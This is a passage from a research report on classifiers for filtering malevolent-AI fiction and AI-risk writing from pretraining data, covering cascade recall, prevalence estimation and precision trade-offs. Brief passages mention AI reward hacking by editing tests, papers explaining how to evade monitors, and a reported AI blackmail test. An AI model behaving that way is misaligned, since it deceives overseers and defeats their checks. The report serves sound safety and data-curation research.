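The prompted classifier, Sonnet, scored 0.96, and the fine-tuned one scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers ran the small fine-tuned classifier and tried two additions. Also flagging documents that contained many of the listed names did not consistently improve the filter, perhaps because the classifier had already caught most of them. Having Sonnet review the flagged documents made the filter worse, even though Sonnet had scored higher in the comparison.

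They suggest distribution shift as the explanation. Every test document was an answer to an exam-style question, written by some version of the same model. The two classes also came from different question sets, so a classifier could do well by telling weapons questions from school science. A real corpus contains patents, news stories, histories of the Cold War and textbooks with one dangerous paragraph, and many of these documents contain both harmful and harmless material.

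This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Testing it would require hand-labelling a few hundred real pages from the corpus and scoring both classifiers on them. They did read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched the intended target. This checks precision, but it does not measure how much harmful text the filter missed or how much Sonnet wrongly cleared.

The order of the steps may also have contributed. Sonnet reviewed only the documents that the first classifier had flagged, so it could not add any that the classifier had missed. Its review could improve precision but could only reduce recall, because the harmful documents it cleared went back into the training data.

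### Recall in a cascade

Two classifiers in sequence form a cascade. A target document has to get past every stage, so the recall of the whole is the product of the recalls of the stages, each measured on the target documents that reach it:

*R* = *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub>

If EleutherAI's blocklist really has a recall of 98%, and ModernBERT catches 95% of the target documents it receives, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93% of all target documents. If a keyword stage found only 70% of stories about hostile machines, the cascade would catch 67% of them with the same second stage and 70% with a perfect one.

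Each stage also reduces false alarms, which is why this loss is accepted. The next table shows how two hypothetical stages would filter a million documents, 1,000 of them in the target class. A small encoder with a loose threshold catches 95% of the target documents and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. A prompted large model then catches 90% of the target documents that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

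| | Target documents | Other documents | Share on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After the encoder | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| After the large model | 855 | 999 | 46% |

The large model has to process only about 51,000 documents, and overall recall is 85.5%. But more than half of the final flags are wrong, because the target is so rare. The large model's false-positive rate may also be higher than 2%, since the documents an encoder wrongly flags are harder to classify than average.

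Developers can also run two classifiers in parallel and flag a document if either one does, as Chen and colleagues did with their list of names. If one classifier misses 30% of the target documents, the other misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. In practice, the gain in recall is usually smaller because two classifiers often miss the same documents. The combined result also includes the false alarms of both.

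### A proposed cascade for malevolent-AI text

The following design is a proposal that nobody has built or tested. A small encoder would score every document without a keyword filter first, so it would also score stories that contain no telltale words. For each document that scored above a low threshold, a large model would label attributes such as whether an AI makes choices and what it does to people. Fixed rules would then use these attributes to decide whether the document fits whichever category the developer wants to find. The large model would also label a random sample of the documents that the encoder rejected, and people would check some of its labels in both groups.

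For a corpus of 410 million documents, the size EleutherAI used, the encoder would use a few per cent of the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The large model would probably use more. If the encoder passed 5% of the documents to the large model, and each took 0.9 seconds of GPU time, this second stage would need about 5,200 GPU-hours, a third as many as training. Passing 1% would reduce that to about 1,000.

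Seeds for fiction could come from library catalogues of novels about artificial minds, fan-fiction archives and film plot summaries, and seeds for AI-risk writing could come from safety papers, forum essays and news reports of incidents. A developer should choose most seeds by subject rather than by searching for words like "robot", or the encoder will learn to match those keywords.

It also needs *hard negatives*, documents that resemble the target but lie outside it. With too few, a classifier may learn to recognise the topic rather than the conduct. *Knowingly Wrong* reports this kind of error in Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which flagged 48.8% of a set of prudent financial advice and 18.3% of a set of good medical advice, although a GPT-4o judge found nothing harmful in either set. Llama Guard has a category for specialised advice, and both good and bad advice triggered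 it.

Tice and colleagues created synthetic documents in which AIs choose the aligned action, on average about 2,800 for each of 2,671 test scenarios. These would supply many hard negatives, and their misaligned counterparts would supply matching positives. Because language models wrote all of these documents, a classifier trained mainly on them could fail on human writing, so the test data should consist of real pages. All the documents about one scenario should also stay in the same data split.

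A language model could make more hard negatives by changing one fact in a real story. In the earlier story about a house that reads Anna's letters and lies to her doctor, the house could become her husband. Nearly every other word would stay the same, but the story would no longer be about an AI. Other useful negatives include stories in which people mistreat a harmless robot, or in which a human commits the murder and a robot cleans the floor. If the definition excludes ghosts and aliens, the negatives should also include stories about them.

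### Using existing classifiers of genre and topic

Wettig and colleagues have released their topic and format classifiers as part of a tool called WebOrganizer. Searching for malevolent-AI fiction only in pages that the tool labels as creative writing could miss pages in other categories that describe an AI killing people. The creative writing category covers short stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics, but the definitions put film transcripts under audio transcripts, along with podcasts and court hearings. An encyclopedia's plot summary would probably count as a knowledge article, and a story posted in a forum thread as part of a comment section.

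The format classifier's accuracy figures also need care because they cover only the 79% of test pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. Transcripts of staged tests and forecasts told as stories are likely to be among the excluded pages.

If such a classifier came first in the cascade, any relevant documents it wrongly rejected would never reach the later stages, which would lower overall recall. It is safer to run it on documents that the encoder has already flagged and use its output as one source of evidence about whether a text is fiction. Topic labels are even less useful for narrowing the search because they classify a story by its subject, so a story about a murderous hospital computer could be labeled as health.

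Automatic clustering, which groups pages by similarity without labels, is no substitute for a trained classifier. Wettig and colleagues found that the clusters matched topic much more closely than format, scoring 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match).

### Finding AI-safety papers

Researchers who study the AI literature have built classifiers for safety papers. These could help find text that explains how an AI could misbehave, which is the know-how target.

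An early test suggests that AI-risk writing is hard to label. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) gave crowdworkers and language models detailed instructions and 50 labelled examples, then asked them to decide whether a work counted as research on the safety of transformative AI. The crowdworkers reached an F1 of 0.609 and GPT-3 reached 0.656, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.344. Current models should do far better than GPT-3, but the crowdworkers' score suggests that the people who check a model's labels will need to know the field.

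Later projects define the subject differently. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to check whether a paper concerned AI safety and reliability, then assign it to one of eight categories and give a reason for the choice. Those categories include research on bias, whereas *Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of 69,290 papers, separates ethics and fairness from a category for misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems.

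The narrower category would be a better starting point, but it still includes papers on chemical weapons and on how to interpret models. Neither scheme labels papers by whether they explain a method that a model could use. A developer could first check the classifier on web pages, where papers appear without tidy abstracts and alongside blog posts about them, and then use a large model to identify which papers in the narrower category explain such a method.

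### Long documents and other languages

A 50,000-word novel fills about eight of ModernBERT's windows. If the encoder flags 5% of harmless windows, and one flagged window sends the whole book to the large model, about a third of harmless novels of that length will be sent (1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup> = 34%, assuming the errors are independent). A developer who saved every window's score could instead require several high scores before sending a book, or send only the high-scoring windows.

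Windows also cause misses. A story may introduce its computer in chapter 1 and call it "she" from then on, so a window from chapter 5 may show her killing someone without any sign that she is a machine. The developer could put the title, the web address and a short summary of the opening at the start of each window. Web addresses help classify genre, raising the accuracy of Wettig and colleagues' format classifier from 88.9% to 91.8%. But the encoder may learn which sites host robot stories and stop using the text, so the test data should include sites that are not in the training data.

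Other languages need their own training examples. EleutherAI and Tice et al. both worked with English web text, and some clues that an English encoder learns will not transfer. In English, "it" often marks a character as a machine. In German, the word for computer is masculine, so a story can use *er* for both a computer and a man. The Turkish pronoun *o* covers "he", "she" and "it".

Translating the English seeds would be an easy start, but translated text differs from what people write in their own language, so training on it would introduce another distribution shift. It would be more reliable to train a multilingual encoder on real pages in each language, with labels from a large model and checks by native speakers. The developer would then need to measure recall separately for every language, because a good average can hide a language in which the classifier finds almost nothing.

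## How much of a pretraining corpus is this kind of text?

The closest published figures come from a keyword blocklist by Tice and colleagues, which flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data and 7.88% of their midtraining data. The list was deliberately broad, so these rates don't measure prevalence, and nobody has reported how much of the flagged text concerns hostile machines or AI risk. Tice and colleagues also worked to a limit of 10%, so the rates partly reflect where they stopped adding terms.

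Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of how much of any pretraining corpus is malevolent-AI fiction or AI-risk writing. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, which gives only rough limits. If the filter caught everything in their broad target category, that category makes up at most 9.3% of the data. If it caught 85%, the upper limit is 10.9% (9.3 ÷ 0.85). The flag rate gives no useful lower limit. If 1% of the flagged text is on target and the filter missed nothing, the prevalence is 0.09%.

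This uncertainty makes their main experiment harder to interpret. In one condition, they added about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about misaligned AIs to 500 billion tokens of web text. This increased the amount of such text by half if it already made up 2% of the web data, but multiplied it by eleven if it made up 0.1%. The balance between bad and good examples is also unknown, because nobody has counted them.

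### From a flag rate to a prevalence

To turn a flag rate into a prevalence, reviewers have to read two random samples, one of flagged documents and one of unflagged documents. The formula is

prevalence = *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *m*

where *f* is the flag rate, *p* is the precision, and *m* is the share of unflagged documents that belong to the target class. The first term is the target text that the filter caught, and the second is the target text that it missed.

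Suppose a filter flags 9.3% of the documents in a corpus, and reviewers find 40 target documents among 400 flagged ones and 1 among 2,000 unflagged ones. All of these figures except the flag rate are invented.

| | Share of corpus | Documents read | On target | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.3% | 400 | 40 (10%) | 0.930% |
| Not flagged | 90.7% | 2,000 | 1 (0.05%) | 0.045% |
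| Total | 100% | 2,400 | 41 | 0.975% |

Target documents make up about 0.975% of the corpus, roughly a tenth of the share that the filter flags. The filter caught 0.930 of those 0.975 percentage points, so its recall is about 95%. Dividing the 41 target documents by the 2,400 read would overstate the prevalence at 1.7%, because flagged documents make up a sixth of the sample but less than a tenth of the corpus.

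The recall figure depends almost entirely on one document. With a single hit in 2,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 79,000 to about 1 in 360, which corresponds to a recall from 99.9% down to 79%. Even finding no target documents would not have proved perfect recall, since a true rate of 1 in 670 would produce an empty sample about one time in 20.

The prevalence estimate is more robust, ranging only from 0.93% to 1.18% between the same two extremes. Most of its uncertainty comes from the flagged sample, where 40 hits in 400 could reflect a true precision of about 7% to 13%. Taking both samples into account, the prevalence is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

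Rarer targets are harder to measure. Suppose the reviewers count only malevolent-AI fiction, and find 4 stories among the 400 flagged documents and 1 among the 2,000 unflagged ones. The estimated prevalence is now 0.093% + 0.045%, or about 0.14%, and the single unflagged story accounts for a third of it. The estimated recall is 67%, but sampling uncertainty in the unflagged count alone means it could be anywhere from 27% to nearly 100%. A developer interested in fiction therefore needs to review the unflagged sample carefully.

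### How many documents to read

At a minute per document, one person would need 40 hours to read all 2,400. A developer who only wants to estimate prevalence would do better to read about 1,400 flagged documents and 1,000 unflagged ones. With the rates in the first example, this split would reduce the margin of error from about 0.29 to 0.19 percentage points, but it would make the estimate of recall even less certain.

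Measuring recall well requires far more reading. If reviewers read 20,000 unflagged documents and found 10 on target, recall would be between about 92% and 98%. Reading that many documents would take more than 300 hours.

If reviewers use an encoder to pick out likely misses among the unflagged documents, those form a third group, which enters the formula with its own share of the corpus. This usually makes the estimate more precise, but the remaining unflagged documents still determine the worst case. Suppose the third group makes up 2% of the corpus and the remaining unflagged documents make up 88.7%. If reviewers read 1,500 of those remaining documents and find nothing, the rate there could still be 0.2%, which would add 0.18 percentage points to the prevalence.

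Reviewers' mistakes also matter more among the unflagged documents. Even a reviewer who wrongly marks 1 irrelevant document in 1,000 would produce 2 false hits in the unflagged sample, twice the number of real ones in the example. A second person should check every hit in that group. Missed documents are harder to check for because someone would have to reread the whole sample, but mixing in a few known target documents would show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

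A developer who only wants to measure a corpus can use a large model for much of the reading. Large models take too much compute to filter a whole corpus, but measurement only requires a sample. At 0.9 seconds of GPU time per document, the rate Minder and colleagues needed for longer comments, labelling 200,000 random documents would take 50 GPU-hours. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 200 of those documents would be on target. People would still have to check some of the model's labels. If the labels record separate attributes, the developer can use the same sample to estimate prevalence under every target definition.

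### Two audits of other categories

Studies measuring other rare or contested kinds of text in pretraining corpora show which parts of the method are easy to get wrong.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an existing classifier to search 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. They counted the documents for which it was the most likely label. The share of documents ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered.

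They then asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts, most of which the classifier had scored highly. The speakers agreed fairly well about which texts contained features of the language, with a kappa of 0.75, but they often disagreed with the classifier:

| Classifier's score | Documents in C4 | Share that annotators confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
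| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was least reliable on the documents it scored highest. Many of the wrongly flagged documents were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which the classifier seems to have treated as strong evidence. A classifier for malevolent-AI fiction could easily make the same mistake with a page that lists *Terminator* box sets. Reviewers should therefore sample flagged documents at every score, including the highest.

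Even this careful check does not establish the prevalence. The table covers about 60,000 documents, while the classifier flagged about 281,000 in C4, so the precision of most flags is unknown. The annotators also read only texts the classifier had selected, so there is no estimate of what it missed. The published shares are flag rates, like the 9.30% figure, though Deas and colleagues provide much more information about how far to trust them.

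For the four largest corpora, they analysed a random selection of shards, the files into which a corpus is divided. The RedPajama-v2 sample contained 176 million documents, yet the 99% confidence interval on its estimate of 0.18% is ±0.09 percentage points. If that many documents had been chosen independently, the interval would be about a hundred times narrower. It is so wide probably because documents in the same shard resemble each other, so a few unusual shards can shift the result. Sampling a few documents from every shard would therefore be better than analysing every document in a few shards.

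*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses reservoir sampling, which avoids this problem. The program keeps the first *N* documents it reads. It then keeps each later document, number *i*, with probability *N*/*i* and, if it does, discards a random one from the current sample. At the end, every document in the corpus has had the same chance of selection, and the program didn't need to know the corpus's size in advance.

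Ceron and colleagues used a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, to label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, after smaller encoders, including ModernBERT, did badly on documents unlike their training data. In Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, the model labelled 4.2% of documents as left-leaning and 1.5% as right-leaning. To check the sample, they compared 100,000 documents with a separate draw of 200,000 and found a left-leaning share of 4.1% in one and 4.3% in the other.

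This agreement shows that the samples were large enough, but not that the labels were right, because the classifier would make the same kinds of mistake in both samples. Its accuracy figures come from 900 news articles labelled by people. It found 66% of the left-leaning articles and wrongly labelled 14.1% of the neutral ones as left-leaning.

There is a standard formula for correcting a flag rate with error rates measured elsewhere:

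prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For left-leaning text in Dolma, the formula gives (4.2 − 14.1) / (66 − 14.1), or about −19%, which is impossible. The formula is sound, but the error rates don't transfer to the web. A neutral news article about Congress is easy to mistake for a partisan one, whereas most neutral web pages have nothing to do with politics, so the false-positive rate on the web must be much lower. For the same reason, error rates measured on LessWrong posts and safety papers can't be used to correct a count of AI-risk writing on the web.

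Classifier errors can also distort comparisons between categories. Ceron and colleagues conclude that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, by 2.8 to 1 in Dolma. But on the news test, the classifier mislabelled neutral articles as left-leaning 2.6 times as often as it labelled them right-leaning. False alarms alone could therefore produce a ratio close to the one they found. Their conclusion may still be right, and the prominence of The Guardian and HuffPost among the left-leaning sources gives it some independent support. Reading a few hundred of the flagged web pages would show how much of the ratio is real. Anyone who compares the numbers of hostile and friendly AIs in a corpus will need to do the same, particularly if the classifier tends to mistake neutral writing about AI for hostile fiction.

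### Counting phrases

Researchers can also skip the classifier and count exact phrases. An index of the corpus, similar to the one at the back of a book, can show how many times any phrase occurs without rescanning the text. The count has no sampling error because it covers every document.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, used such an index to find out where chatbots learned to deny being conscious. She compared Dolma with the Pile, an older corpus assembled before transcripts of AI assistants were common. Phrases that report a machine's speech, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded", occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma. Dolma has nearly seven times as many tokens, which accounts for most of the tenfold increase. The rate is 0.36 per billion tokens in the Pile and 0.54 in Dolma.

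Her full counts allow a closer look. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens, with upper- and lower-case versions added together.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the AI responded" | 0.29 | 0.28 | none |
| "the chatbot said", "the chatbot replied" or "asked the chatbot" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 3.9 times |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 2.8 times |
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | new |
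| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 1.6 times |

The control phrase in the last row, which has nothing to do with machines, grew slightly more than the machine-speech phrases did overall (1.6 times compared with 1.5). Some of the apparent growth in writing about talking machines could therefore come from a general difference between the corpora, such as more informal writing in Dolma. Deas and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplied 78% of Dolma's documents but only 3% of those in the version of the Pile they examined. The chatbot phrases grew more than a general difference between the corpora would explain. "The AI responded", the phrase most likely to appear in a science-fiction story, did not grow at all.

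These counts can't be converted into a prevalence. If each of the 1,415 occurrences in Dolma came from a separate 1,000-token story about a hostile machine, the stories would make up 0.00005% of the corpus. The true figure must be far higher, because writers can report a machine's speech in many other ways, and most stories would name the machine or call it "it" or "she". Other errors inflate the estimate. Many of the 1,415 occurrences presumably come from harmless exchanges, such as a machine giving someone a train time, and an exact phrase match can't show whether the speaker was lying. One long chat log can also contain the phrase 50 times.

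Phrase counts are better suited to comparing corpora, if the phrases include controls. A developer could also read 100 random matches for each phrase to see how many come from target documents. That would make the counts a little more informative, but they would still miss stories that use other words.

### Why the answer differs between corpora

Even with a perfect classifier, the answer depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents and 20 of them are on target: 19 forum posts of 1,000 tokens each and one novel of 65,000 tokens. If the other documents average 1,000 tokens, the target class is 0.2% of the documents but 0.83% of the tokens. The share of tokens is usually more relevant because it is closer to the share of training spent on this text. One way to measure it directly is to pick random token positions in the corpus and judge the passage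 around each, which weights documents by length.

It isn't always clear whether published figures are shares of documents or of tokens. Tice and colleagues' 9.30% matches the drop in tokens, but their 7.88% for midtraining data doesn't match the drop from 50 billion to 46.6 billion tokens, which is 6.8%. They don't explain the difference. If 7.88% is a share of documents, the flagged ones were shorter than average, which would be surprising because longer documents have more chances to match a list when the whole text is searched.

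Quality filtering can change the share by much more, because it removes most of the crawled text. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open language model of that name, an English-language filter and simple rules, such as removing documents with fewer than five sentences, reduced 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.7 billion. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues filtered a pool of 240 trillion tokens down to DCLM, a recommended training set of 3.8 trillion, or 1.6% of the pool. If their filters kept AI-risk writing at twice the average rate, it would be twice as prevalent in the training set as in the pool.

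Deas and colleagues' classifier flagged a share of documents about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages taken from FineWeb, than in FineWeb itself. A filter that favours educational pages would probably also remove a lot of fiction about murderous robots while keeping essays and papers about AI risk.

Blocklists built for other purposes also affect how much of this text a corpus contains. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that C4 excludes every page containing any word on a list of obscene terms. Deas and colleagues found that this filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those their classifier had flagged. Thrillers contain more swearing than technical reports, so the filter probably removed a larger share of malevolent-AI fiction than of AI-risk writing.

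Duplicates also affect prevalence. If 40 websites post the same story about a rogue computer, it counts 40 times in a raw crawl and perhaps once after the corpus builders remove near-duplicates. Developers may then repeat some sources during training, so the prevalence in a stored corpus can differ from the prevalence in the text a model is trained on. Tice and colleagues, for example, replaced the documents their filter removed by sampling again from the ones they had kept.

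All of these corpora are largely or entirely English. C4 includes only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, while the Olmo 3 filter used a threshold of 65%. None of the figures here apply to Japanese or Polish web text, which includes science fiction and public debate about AI specific to those languages.

The date of the crawl may matter most. C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019. DCLM stops before 2023, so the 9.30% figure comes from a web that had barely begun to discuss ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The *Dolma* paper (2024) lists 25 Common Crawl crawls from early 2020 to early 2023 (labelled 2020-05 to 2023-06, by year and week), and nearly all predate ChatGPT. Comparing Dolma with the Pile therefore shows little of the growth in this kind of text since ChatGPT's release.

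AI-risk writing has surely become a larger share of the web since then. It now includes, for example, news reports about Anthropic's blackmail test, which pages collected before 2023 could not contain. It is less clear whether malevolent-AI fiction has grown as fast. People were writing about murderous computers long before 2022, though chatbots may since have added a lot of fiction.

The growth would be fairly easy to measure. A developer could take one Common Crawl release from each year since 2019, apply the same language filter and deduplication to all of them, and have the same large model and reviewers label a random sample from each. With 200,000 documents a year and a prevalence near 0.1%, each sample would contain about 200 target documents, enough to detect a 50% rise from one year to the next, as long as the reviewers don't know each document's year.

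## How should precision be traded against recall?

The rarer a classifier's target is, the larger the share of its flags that will be wrong. Malevolent-AI fiction and AI-risk writing are probably a small part of any general web corpus, so a filter that does very well in testing can still remove more harmless text than target text. How much this matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and researchers disagree about that.

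### Why rare targets mean low precision

Let *v* be the prevalence, *r* the recall and *q* the false-positive rate. The classifier's correct flags make up *v* × *r* of the corpus, and its false alarms make up (1 − *v*) × *q*. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

precision = *vr* / (*vr* + (1 − *v*)*q*)

The table applies this to two invented classifiers and a corpus of 100,000 documents, 1% of them on target.

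| | Loose classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Target documents flagged, out of 1,000 | 950 | 800 |
| Other documents flagged, out of 99,000 | 1,980 | 99 |
| Share of the corpus flagged | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Precision | 32% | 89% |

The loose classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents. Because this corpus has 99 harmless documents for every target document, the classifier's false alarms outnumber its correct flags by two to one.

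Developers often test classifiers on balanced sets, in which half the documents are on target. The loose classifier would have a precision of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02), or 98%, on such a set, and would beat the strict classifier on F1, 0.96 to 0.89. On the corpus, the strict classifier has the higher F1, 0.84 to 0.48. F1 may not be the right measure for either use, but a developer who saw only the balanced scores would not know that two-thirds of the documents removed by the loose classifier would be harmless.

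Precision reaches 50% only if recall divided by the false-positive rate is at least the number of harmless documents per target document, which is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives 47.5 for the loose classifier and 800 for the strict one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, their precision would be 4.5% and 44%.

Measuring such low false-positive rates takes many ordinary web pages. If a classifier flags none of 3,000 random harmless pages, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If we tested only 300 pages and it flagged none, the rate could still be as high as 1% at the same confidence level.

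The pages also need to be typical of the corpus. The published scores of EleutherAI's blocklist imply that it flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in its mixed test set, but it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the main pretraining data. Many of the harmless test documents were biology papers or web pages that the list had already selected.

### What happened when EleutherAI moved its threshold

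EleutherAI released models trained on several versions of its filtered data, which show how much a threshold can matter. The table gives the share of documents removed for each version.

| Filter | Main pretraining data | Later training data |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

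Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 more than halved the removals in the later data. In the main data, the 0.5 threshold removed 0.94% of documents, or about 11% of those the blocklist selected. That 11% matches the share of blocklisted pages that Llama, the labelling model, put in the target class. The higher threshold may therefore remove roughly the right number of documents, although the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels and would reproduce some of their errors.

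EleutherAI's researchers preferred the lower threshold for their main experiments because they wanted to miss as little as possible. The random samples they published of the removed documents include a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. They acknowledged that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but did not measure precision on the corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

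A filter for virology can flag news about the pandemic by mistake because the two share vocabulary. A filter for writing about dangerous AI would have similar trouble with business news, since an article about a chip maker's share price may mention AI, risk and competition without describing a hostile machine.

### What a false positive costs

Wrongly removing a recipe does little harm, because a pretraining corpus has millions of others. But an AI filter's false alarms will mostly fall on texts about AI, such as machine-learning tutorials, policy papers and essays on ethics. Suppose the corpus of 100,000 documents includes 3,000 harmless ones about AI, and 1,500 of the loose classifier's 1,980 false alarms are among them. The corpus then loses half of its harmless writing about AI, even though the overall false-positive rate is 2%. A developer should therefore measure the false-positive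 rate separately for writing about AI.

Such losses can fall unevenly, as they did when the C4 corpus was cleaned with a list of obscene terms originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

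The list also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The paper warns that models trained on the filtered data will work less well for the people whose writing is missing, and advises against using blocklists to filter web corpora.

Its corpus statistics also show that counting documents can understate how much text a filter removes. The list removed 7.6% of C4's documents (395 million to 365 million) but 21% of its tokens (198 billion to 156 billion), because the removed documents were about three times as long, on average, as the ones that stayed.

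Trained classifiers remove less text than word lists but can have the same kind of bias. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples from an August 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each would remove. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A FastText classifier for hate speech removed fewer of both, 0.9% and 0.3%, but the ratio between women and men was larger. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed nearly equal shares at a threshold of 0.8, 0.13% and 0.11%.

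Some of the difference could reflect correct flags, because pornographic actor was the most commonly removed occupation among Western women. The filters also differed in what they removed. Another classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Two developers who both say they removed toxic text may therefore have removed mostly different sentences, and the same could easily happen with "text about evil AI". Running two classifiers on one sample and reading the documents that only one of them flags would show how much the choice of classifier matters.

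### What a miss costs

The loose classifier removes 95% of the target text from the corpus and the strict one removes 80%. If harm is proportional to the amount of target text that remains, the loose classifier prevents only modestly more harm (15 percentage points) but produces 20 times as many false alarms.

The harm may not be proportional to the number of target documents missed. In a corpus of 410 million documents with a prevalence of 1%, the loose classifier would miss 205,000 target documents and the strict one 820,000. A model might learn what fictional AIs are like from either number. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text is enough to influence alignment, whatever the size of the model or corpus. If it is, a developer with a larger corpus would need higher recall to get the same protection.

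Missing a document matters most when the goal is to filter out know-how. One paper can explain a complete method for evading a monitor, whereas one more story about a murderous computer adds little to the thousands that already exist. EleutherAI's researchers similarly suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but less well against general tendencies such as toxicity. They proposed this to explain conflicting results from different studies and did not test it on misalignment.

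### Should developers remove AI-risk writing at all?

Some people who take self-fulfilling misalignment seriously want developers to remove most AI safety writing and general AI discourse, as well as stories about hostile machines. They point out that safety research is an unusually concentrated source of text about AIs that deceive people, escape control and seek power, so a filter that did not remove it would leave much of the problem in place.

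Supporters of filtering also doubt that post-training can fix the damage. Tice and colleagues cite evidence of "alignment elasticity", meaning that models tend to return to behaviour they learned in pretraining when they are trained further. Supporters argue that filtering costs little compared with training a large model, so even a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would justify it. They don't want people to stop writing about AI risk. Many of the same benefits could come from down-weighting this text and adding stories about AIs that help people.

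The main objection is that a model trained this way would understand AI risk badly. Many researchers hope models will help with alignment research, and officials may ask them for advice about AI policy. A model that had read almost nothing about deceptive AI would be a poor assistant for either. Geodesic Research, which made the AI-discourse blocklist, shares this concern and has said that it does not expect to recommend filtering AI discourse out of pretraining data.

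Critics also worry about what happens when training goes wrong. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by editing the tests that a program has to pass. A model that has never read about reward hacking may be less likely to try it. But if the model discovers it anyway and training rewards it, the model has less background for recognising the behaviour as a fault, and may learn a worse lesson from it. A related worry is that developers can at least tell something is wrong when a model acts like a crude film villain, while a model without those stereotypes might misbehave in ways that are harder to notice. Both arguments are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence.

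For a general-purpose assistant, the objections to broad removal seem stronger than the case for it. The model would almost certainly lose knowledge about AI, while the benefit of filtering looks small if the developer also adds good examples. Tice and colleagues report that adding such examples worked about as well alone as it did combined with filtering. A narrow filter for methods of evading oversight is easier to defend because it removes much less and has a clearer purpose.

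Broad removal makes more sense for research models. If a model trained on almost no text about scheming AIs still tried to gain power, researchers could largely rule out imitation as the reason.

Filtering would do somewhat less harm if the missing text were supplied later. EleutherAI found that its filtered models could still use dangerous biological information when it was in the prompt. A researcher could likewise give a filtered model a set of safety papers, though it would probably understand them less well than a model that had learned about the field in training. The same ability makes a know-how filter less effective, because a model with web search could find a description of the monitor it is not supposed to know about.

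Someone who wants all AI-risk writing removed counts a flagged policy paper as a success, but someone who wants the model to understand policy counts it as a serious mistake. A better classifier can't settle this disagreement, so the developer has to choose between the two views before setting a threshold.

### Alternatives to deletion

Developers can reduce the cost of false positives by doing something less drastic with flagged text.

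**Down-weighting** is the simplest option, but it removes harmless and target text in the same ratio as deletion. With the loose classifier, training on flagged documents a quarter as often as on others reduces the amount of training text as much as deleting about 713 target documents and 1,485 harmless ones. Deleting every flagged document removes 950 and 1,980, which is also about two harmless documents for each target document.

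Down-weighting improves the trade-off only if the model can learn most of what it would from all the harmless text by training on a quarter of it. This is likely for facts that many articles repeat, but it may also be true of hostile stories. A more promising version sets the weight by the classifier's score, removing near-certain targets and keeping doubtful documents at, say, half weight.

**Tagging** puts a marker at the start of each flagged document, as in conditional pretraining, and the developer leaves the marker out when people use the finished model. False positives keep all their content. But with a precision of 32%, about two out of three tagged documents would be harmless, and the model might learn that the marker means "this is about AI". Misses also weaken the link between the marker and hostile AIs, because they are examples of hostile AIs without a marker.

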